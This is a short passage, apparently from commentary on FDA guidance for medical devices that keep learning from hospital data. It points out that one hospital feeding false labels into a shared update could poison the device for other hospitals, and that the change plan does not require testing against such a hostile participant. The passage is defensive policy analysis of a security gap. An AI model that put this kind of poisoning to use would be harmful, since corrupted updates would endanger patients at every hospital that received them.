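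The guidance also distinguishes updates that reach every device from those tailored to one hospital or patient. This matters for security because one hospital's false labels could affect other hospitals only through a shared update. The three parts of the plan don't specifically require a manufacturer to test for this, though the FDA's separate cybersecurity requirements might lead the manufacturer to consider a hostile hospital. Without those requirements, a manufacturer whose device learns from 20 hospitals could complete the plan using evidence from honest hospitals alone.
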